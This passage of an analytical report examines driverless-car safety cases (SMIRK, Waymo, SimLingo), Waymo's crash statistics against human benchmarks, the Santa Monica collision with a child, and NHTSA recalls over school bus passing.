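| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

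The anomaly detector brought false detections under the limit by removing 307 of them, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, the only adult man in this test. He probably looked too different from the three people in the training data. Once the system rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single error can make it ignore him for the rest of the encounter.

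The last row of the table has a more basic problem. The original requirement was that in 99 percent of five-image runs, the detector would miss the pedestrian at most once. Borg and colleagues use a threshold of 97 percent when they report the results. SMIRK reached 97.7 percent, so it fails the original target, although they conclude that it meets every requirement.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape, then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK always braked for a pedestrian and never for a shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios.

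One of the two failures is odd because the car barely slowed down. A pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and it was still travelling at 15.99 when it hit her. Braking at 6 metres per second squared from the start would have slowed it to about 8 metres per second. The report gives the delay between the radar's alert and the braking as zero, but that delay could be zero even if the alert came late.

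Borg and colleagues admit many other gaps:

- The test objects that were not people were plain shapes, far less varied than the dogs, signs and bushes on a real road.
- The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off within 10 metres.
- Pedestrians partly outside the picture were much harder to detect. The complete system found 78 percent of them.
- The team designed SMIRK only for upright people, so it may miss someone who has fallen.
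- All pedestrians had the same radar signature.

They also state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its 34 documents cover only one detector, one pedestrian and good weather, so a safety case for a robotaxi would probably have to be much larger.

### Waymo's test of unreasonable risk

Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, explains how the company argues that a car can drive without a human. Waymo judges each software release by whether it achieves an "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk, roughly, as risk that is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards, which leaves a great deal to judgment. UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation use the same idea, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

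Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria Waymo uses:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from the equipment, the driving and the operation of the service |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the likely harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test |
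| Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a reference driver when someone else causes a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | How often the car breaks traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
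| High severity | Scenarios that could seriously injure someone, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve open risks on time |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear once the cars are in service |

In the collision avoidance tests, engineers run the new software through simulated conflicts, such as a car pulling out from a side street, and compare it with a model of a sober, attentive driver. Each scenario counts for or against the software, or as a tie. In a group of 100, the software might do better in 20 and worse in 5. The minimum score applies to the group as a whole, so good results can outweigh bad ones. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how these tests measure both collisions and serious injuries.

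Waymo predicts collision risk for the whole car by combining data from real crashes with simulations of how near misses could have ended. The SMIRK team had no such estimate for a whole car.

The expert responsible for each method then writes a report on the release, a committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects the release. The board can also approve it with restrictions, such as no driving in dense fog, a cap on the number of miles, a start with only a few cars, or fewer miles in a city whose weather is less predictable.

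The committee and the board weigh the twelve results by judgment, not by formula. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add up all the risks of such a complex system into a single number. No criterion automatically takes priority, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past. Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation, which should prevent changes like the one made to SMIRK's 99 percent figure. But it has not published the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

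### What the outside audit covered

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that the policies were followed. They confirmed that the programme meets ISO 15026-2, a standard on the structure of safety cases, and an industry group's guidance on assessing them.

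TÜV SÜD's audit is useful evidence that Waymo builds its safety case in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that the cars are safe. The announcement describes a review of how Waymo manages and assesses the case. It does not report that TÜV SÜD re-ran any tests or judged whether the targets were strict enough.

TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme at the same time, with a site visit of several days, and found that it followed industry best practice. The next month, the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed the assistants. Waymo's criteria already covered stranded cars, with target rates that, according to its paper, depend on the planned fleet size. Neither the criteria nor the audited programme had prepared Waymo for hundreds of cars needing help at once.

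### Safety cases for models that follow instructions

Some newer driving models take instructions in ordinary language, which adds a hazard that earlier safety cases did not cover. The instruction "reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but deadly when a child is behind the car. Yu and colleagues developed a method for such models and applied it to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator using only cameras.

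They started with the usual hazard analysis, listing nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and working out what would happen in each if SimLingo obeyed a dangerous instruction. They then added an analysis of safe instructions, because a car that refused every request would never reach its destination. From these analyses they made two reusable argument templates, one for claiming that a system rejects dangerous instructions and one for claiming that it accepts safe ones.

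So far this is mostly an outline of a safety case. The paper does not report how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions, and the researchers leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for later work. Still, the templates address a problem that robotaxis already have. For example, a Waymo car accepted incorrect information about a school bus from a remote assistant. A safety case for remote assistance needs evidence that the car rejects bad advice, and Waymo has published no figures on that.

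### When the model changes

A safety case covers a particular version of the car. Once engineers retrain the network, the old test results apply to a model that is no longer in use. Lee and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons traditional safety cases don't suit AI. A railway signal's safety case can stay largely the same until the next redesign, but some companies depend on a supplier's model that can change without notice.

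Engineers in the car industry describe the same difficulty. Saeeda and Abraham conducted 16 interviews and found that teams often update software before they update the documents that describe what it should do and the tests that check it. For example, a team may add a function that predicts where pedestrians will walk without writing down how accurate it must be, which leaves the testers with no standard to test it against.

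Architecture and risk analysis can also become inconsistent with each other. One engineer explained that the same risk can receive a different score when the analysis tools change. The study reports the experience of people working in or with the Swedish car industry, so it can't show how common these problems are or whether they have caused crashes. It does suggest that the re-approval step in ISO/PAS 8800 is hard to follow in practice.

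A company does not have to rebuild its whole safety argument after every update, because the hazard analysis, the brake tests and most of the work on the data set remain valid. Waymo also uses data from earlier releases if they behave similarly enough to the new one, checks for results that have worsened, and introduces the new version gradually while staff watch for surprises.

For rare events, though, the evidence has to come largely from older versions of the software. If a car has no crashes of a certain kind in n miles, the true rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95 percent confidence. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every month. Each version then drives about 17 million miles, which, if there are no crashes of a certain kind, is enough to show that they happen less than once in about 6 million miles. To show that deaths are rarer than one in 250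 million miles, roughly the EU's indicative limit, the fleet would need to drive 750 million miles without one. That would take more than three and a half years, during which the software would be replaced more than 40 times.

The case for reusing old evidence is strongest when updates are small. If a company replaces its perception network with a new design, its earlier record on rare crashes is weak evidence of how safe the new car is, and a slow introduction with a low limit on miles protects better.

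### Who looks for the flaws

The people who write a safety case know from the start what it has to conclude, and they usually work for a company that wants to launch. Confirmation bias is an obvious danger, because they may collect tests that the car passes and stop looking for ones it would fail.

Waymo tries to limit this by giving the jobs to different people. Safety experts who did not develop its methods write the safety case, the people who run each method check that it is described correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. The writers also search for defeaters, reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate. These are sensible precautions, but they all take place inside the company.

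SMIRK also had independent testers and formal reviews, yet a target became looser between the requirements and the results, and the paper doesn't discuss why the construction worker accounted for most of the extra misses. Anyone can find both problems because Borg and colleagues published everything. Nobody outside Waymo and the authorities it deals with can check Waymo's safety case this way.

A full safety case contains trade secrets and could help an attacker, so companies have real reasons to keep it secret. Fear of liability also discourages openness. The companies behind SMIRK were so worried about liability that the project removed most traces of who had contributed what, even though SMIRK exists only in a simulator. European, British and UN rules deal with secrecy by giving the authorities access to the manufacturer's evidence.

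None of this justifies withholding the targets. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and only then on minimum values. But a company can publish its own targets before anyone agrees on common ones, which would give the others something to discuss. Waymo could release the target and result for each of its twelve criteria without revealing how its software works.

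### From missed pedestrians to crashes

The hardest link to establish is the one between a detector's errors and people's injuries. In principle the calculation is simple:

crashes per mile = E × M × C

The number of crashes per mile caused by perception losing a pedestrian is E × M × C, where E is the number of times per mile that the car has to react to a pedestrian, M is the share of those encounters in which perception loses the pedestrian for too long, and C is the share of those losses that end in a crash. If E is 1 in 100, M is 1 in 100,000 and C is 1 in 4, the result is one crash in 40 million miles. If M is really 1 in 10,000, it is one in 4 million miles, or about one a week for a fleet of Waymo's size.

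SMIRK's 93 percent target cannot go into this formula because it is measured per image, not per encounter as M is. The team took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed in the simulator that SMIRK performed well with it. SMIRK braked in all 50 pedestrian tests, including those with random changes. Even if these were a random sample of encounters, they would show only that it fails in fewer than about 6 percent of them. To establish that M is below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure, and they would have to repeat this for rain, darkness and each new version of the network.

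The best reply is that a safety case doesn't have to rely on this calculation. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends two separate lines of argument, one based on statistics for the whole car in its real surroundings and the other on particular scenarios. The statistics include crashes from every cause, even unforeseen ones, and scenario tests can reveal dangerous behavior before it hurts anyone. Waymo's criteria include both, and Favarò and colleagues call the choice between them false.

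The two lines support each other less before launch, when the statistics for the whole car come largely from simulation and supervised driving. A company can check its predicted crash rate properly only after its cars have driven many miles without anyone at the wheel. It should therefore publish the prediction before each launch, so that others can compare it with the actual crash rate.

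## What the crash record shows

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles without a driver for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, at least for crashes that injure someone.

In its release of 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figure covers 271.3 million miles in five areas through June.

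| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts are taken from Waymo's safety data page or calculated from its percentages. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and assume that the human rate is exact.

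Three serious crashes is a small number, so the fleet's long-run average over this distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is 85 percent below 58, so luck cannot explain the difference. The main uncertainty is whether 58 is the right number to compare with.

### How to build a human benchmark

Human drivers don't report every scrape, and nobody records exactly where each of them drives. Waymo's researchers therefore estimate the expected number of crashes in several steps:

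1. They take police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They weight each district by how much Waymo drives there. If people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the benchmark is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6, or 5.
3. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the wrong unit would make people look much safer than they are.
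4. They correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injuries. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.
5. They count crashes regardless of fault. A Waymo car that someone hits from behind at a red light counts just as much as one that runs the light, and an injury to anyone involved counts.

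Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 percent.

San Francisco affects the overall reduction more than its share of the mileage would suggest. Its human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so the San Francisco area accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected crashes. Waymo's rates in the two areas are close, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the actual overall reduction would be about 76 percent.

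Some differences remain. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police records would not list such a car either. For example, if a Waymo car made a cyclist swerve into a van, the crash would not count.

### Studies from outside the company

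Kusano and colleagues, who work with Waymo, have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that their first comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found rates 80 percent lower for injury crashes and 55 percent lower for police-reported crashes. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newest data have the same pattern, with 15 such injury crashes against 404 expected.

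The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation. Its researchers took the crash reports that all companies file with NHTSA and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

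IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below the human rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 Waymo crashes, chance alone gives an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent for the reduction. The researchers' judgments about which crashes to count add uncertainty, but if they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they included, Waymo's rate would still be 37 percent below the human rate.

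The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The San Francisco result is surprising because Waymo's page reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there, more than in any other area. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting standards may explain the smaller difference. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure.

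Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring driverless cars, reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Both differences were statistically significant.

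Claims also depend partly on fault, since a driver who is hit while waiting at a light rarely has to pay. The Swiss Re study therefore adds some information about fault to the crash counts, but it is less independent than the IIHS study because Waymo was involved.

### Rear-end crashes

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of 183, were rear-end collisions. Human drivers would have had 169 such crashes.

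In rear-end crashes involving Waymo's cars, the Waymo is usually the car in front. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others at a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers and were rear-ended at a rate 40 percent below, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The second figure suggests that Waymo's cars don't often cause crashes by braking unexpectedly, a common worry about driverless cars, because a fleet that did so should be rear-ended more than human drivers are. It may still happen in individual cases.

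Jang examined the same question for all companies, though most of the driverless crashes involved Waymo. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

### Other companies' cars

Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies, which must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage. The IIHS researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, and 10 for Zoox, which belongs to Amazon. Without mileage, it is unclear whether Zoox had few crashes because it drove safely or because it drove very little.

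Jang avoided this problem by studying the mix of crashes instead of the rate. Jang used a language model to sort companies' written reports by crash type, then compared driverless crashes from 2021–2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. The mix cannot establish safety, however, because a fleet with a great many crashes of other kinds could also have a small share of single-vehicle crashes.

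Waymo's record is weak evidence of what another developer's software can do. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Waymo's system is also nominally level 4, although Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi fleet and a crash in these tests is not equivalent to one on the road.

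### Empty cars and average drivers

Driverless cars may have lower injury figures partly because they often carry no one. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14 percent of those with an empty driverless car, 44 percent of those with an occupied one and 66 percent of those with human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars.

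Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figures show the same 82 percent reduction as the injury figures, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the result.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver of British law. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. But careful drivers would have to be 5.6 times as safe as the average driver to match Waymo's injury rate. If they were twice as safe, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent lower than theirs.

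The Swiss Re study also compared self-driving cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, a stricter standard because newer cars have better safety equipment. It found that the self-driving cars had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a better average safety record is not enough if a car shifts risk onto vulnerable people or drives in a way that would be negligent for a person. Waymo's data address the first concern fairly well, since injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by even more than injury crashes overall. The second concern remains open because crash counts don't record how a car drives when it doesn't crash.

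### Too few miles to measure deaths

About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has a true death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e<sup>−rn</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so a fleet with no deaths in n miles has a 95 percent upper limit of 3/n on its death rate, the same limit already used for rare crashes. The fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death for that limit to fall to the human rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published this calculation in 2016 to show that proving safety by test driving before launch would be impractical.

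Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026 and has since passed it, but the calculation assumes that nobody died. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It includes any fatal crashes in its count of three serious crashes, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. The table gives the result for each possible number of fatal crashes, assuming one death in each.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Chance of so few at the average human rate | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
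|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.9 |

Even one death would make the record compatible with a rate well above the human average. Waymo would then need about 430 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to show at this level of confidence that its rate is below the human average. With three deaths, it would need about 705 million.

The human figure is also only roughly comparable. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people who died, not vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average, and agrees that it has not driven far enough to produce statistically significant results on deaths.

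Waymo has produced indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and putting its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the company's own simulator. They also cover only crashes that people caused, and a learned driver might make fatal mistakes of a kind that people don't.

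The large fall in serious injuries is better evidence, because the kinds of collision that cause serious injuries also cause deaths. Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers on the same streets, but nobody can yet say how many fewer.

### What a fleet average hides

The 271.3 million miles were driven over several years with different versions of the software. Waymo says that combining them is normal practice in road safety research and that dividing them into smaller groups would make the results less certain. Both points are fair, but a bad update would change the average very slowly.

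If a new version of Waymo's driving system doubled the injury crash rate for a month in which the fleet drove 17 million miles, the fleet would have about 23 injury crashes instead of 11. The cumulative reduction would fall only from 82 percent to 81, a change few readers would notice.

Cumulative figures can make steady progress hard to interpret. Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers through December 2025, 94 percent fewer through March 2026 and 95 percent fewer through June. All three percentages are consistent with a total of about three serious crashes. Waymo may therefore have had no serious crashes in roughly 100 million miles during the first half of 2026, while human drivers would have had about 21 over the same distance. That would be more impressive than the change from 92 to 95 percent suggests. Publishing results for each period would make improvements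 and setbacks easier to see.

An average is also weak evidence about safety in new places. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time. Waymo's cars also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, so luck is a very unlikely explanation there.

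The benchmarks cover only surface streets, so they are not evidence about freeways, where mistakes happen at much higher speed. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Neither the human nor the driverless data include snow. Freeways, roads outside the mapped urban areas, and snow are each a possible distribution shift.

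Rare situations have little effect on the average crash rate, even in familiar cities. A fault that caused one serious crash every 100 million miles would add two or three crashes to the count, while human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. But if Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars, such a fault could cause several serious crashes a year.

Crash data also omit many kinds of bad driving because no collision occurs. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three had entered freeway construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo had reported no collisions from the closed-lane problem. NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA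 opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions from that problem either. Another Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin (The Verge Today, 2026).

Each of these is a warning about crashes that could happen later. A car that passes stopped school buses will usually hit nobody, because no child is crossing. The problem will show up in the injury rate only after a child has been hurt.

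### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto the street where she was crossing midblock. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB reports that she fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and that a remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

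Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The difference matters for the girl's injuries because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. Waymo's claim is physically plausible. If the car and the human driver in Waymo's model both braked at 8 metres per second squared, the car would have had to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier. But Waymo's post does not give the modelled driver's reaction time or braking force, or the distance at which the girl became visible, so outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure.

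The larger problem is the phrase "in this same situation", which appears to mean that the human driver is in the same place at the same speed, so that the comparison covers only who brakes better. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars near a school might already have slowed down.

If the car had been traveling at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming she appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. With constant braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6², or 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15², or 225.

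The same arithmetic applies to the attentive driver in Waymo's model. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 93 units of braking distance, and stopping from 10 mph takes slightly more, at 100. But a driver at 10 mph covers much less ground before starting to brake, so the modelled driver would probably have missed the girl at that speed.

Waymo's model is evidence that the car reacted faster than a person would have. It doesn't show whether the car should have been going more slowly, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the company draws from it. Driving at 17 mph was not necessarily careless. Many attentive parents drive past schools at that speed, and a car that drove very slowly past every parked vehicle would be of little use.

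The collision should count as one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's statistics, regardless of who was at fault or what the model predicts. This is a strength of the crash-rate method, because the company cannot remove a case by arguing that a human driver would have done worse.

Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that the collision added to criticism from labour leaders, and that critics wanted the service suspended. On 28 January, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation covering an estimated 3,067 cars. It is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to posted speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact. The NTSB released preliminary findings on 3 March, but neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December.

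## How US regulators correct a learned driver

The Santa Monica investigations began after a car hit a child, and most American regulation of driverless cars is similarly reactive. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking type approval as they do in Europe, and NHTSA acts if those vehicles prove dangerous.

### Self-certification, defects and permits

A manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards tests how well a computer drives, so the electric Jaguars in Waymo's fleet could meet them all even if their software ignored red lights.

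NHTSA's power over the software comes from the law on defects. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a free remedy. This is called a recall, even though a software defect can be fixed without bringing the car in. If NHTSA suspects a defect that the company has not reported, it can open an investigation, demand documents and eventually order a recall. It can also open a recall query, which examines whether the remedy for an earlier recall worked.

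NHTSA applies the same recall process and safety law whether or not a product contains AI. In October 2026, it opened a recall query about Ford's Maverick pickups because five owners had complained that their rear-view cameras still froze after a software update. Two weeks later, it opened one about Waymo. Waymo fills in the same form as a company recalling faulty brake hoses, and enters its ADS as "equipment". Congress has considered special laws for driverless cars since at least 2017, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that the Senate never voted on. But when NHTSA demanded documents from Waymo in December 2025, it relied on the general vehicle safety law.

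Companies must also report crashes under a 2021 NHTSA order, Standing General Order 2021-01. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. The order covers only crashes, so a car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off does not appear in these reports unless it hits something.

States set traffic law and decide who may drive on their roads. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and another from its Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in them. The DMV can restrict its permit immediately if it finds a danger. California police long had no way to ticket a car without a driver, but since July 2026 state law has let them send the company a notice of noncompliance.

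### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. While the lights are flashing and the arm is out, other drivers generally have to stop and wait, because children may be crossing.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. The agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It knew of only this incident but considered earlier ones very likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

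The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, soon reported 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing them since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (The Robot Report). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when students travel to and from school. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall in early December but refused to suspend service around schools because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

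Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives an unusually clear account of the fault:

1. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses.
2. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
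4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

The priority features had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour, so a change to prediction created a fault in how the cars obeyed a traffic law. It is unclear from the filing whether the new method was a retrained network. It was probably at least partly learned, since Waymo's prediction software is, but a bad interaction between two pieces of hand-written code can also cause this kind of fault.

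Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after the last car received the correction. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, all from before 17 November, and no collisions.

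### Violations after the fix

Austin's count kept rising, reaching 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and 23 later that month, according to Education Week (2026).

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, three of them before the car had sent its question.

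The November update changed how the car weighed the bus against keeping out of the way. It could not prevent this violation, because the car had already stopped and the wrong information came from a person. An engineer who tested only whether the update fixed the original fault might have concluded that it worked.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). NHTSA states that "a majority" of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025.

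Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. If that total includes the 12 incidents that led to citations before the fix, at least 13 must have come after it, since NHTSA says most did.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, whereas nearly a year passed between the correction and the query. If there were 20 incidents before the correction and 30 after it, the rate would have fallen from about 2.2 a week to 0.6, while the fleet's mileage roughly doubled. School holidays would make the real improvement smaller, and NHTSA does not say when its count ended. Bot Mutiny also reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but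 not every violation leads to a citation.

A better measure would be the rate of violations per stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped bus. With that rate for each software version, NHTSA could tell how much the update helped and whether a later version made things worse.

### From Phoenix to US 101

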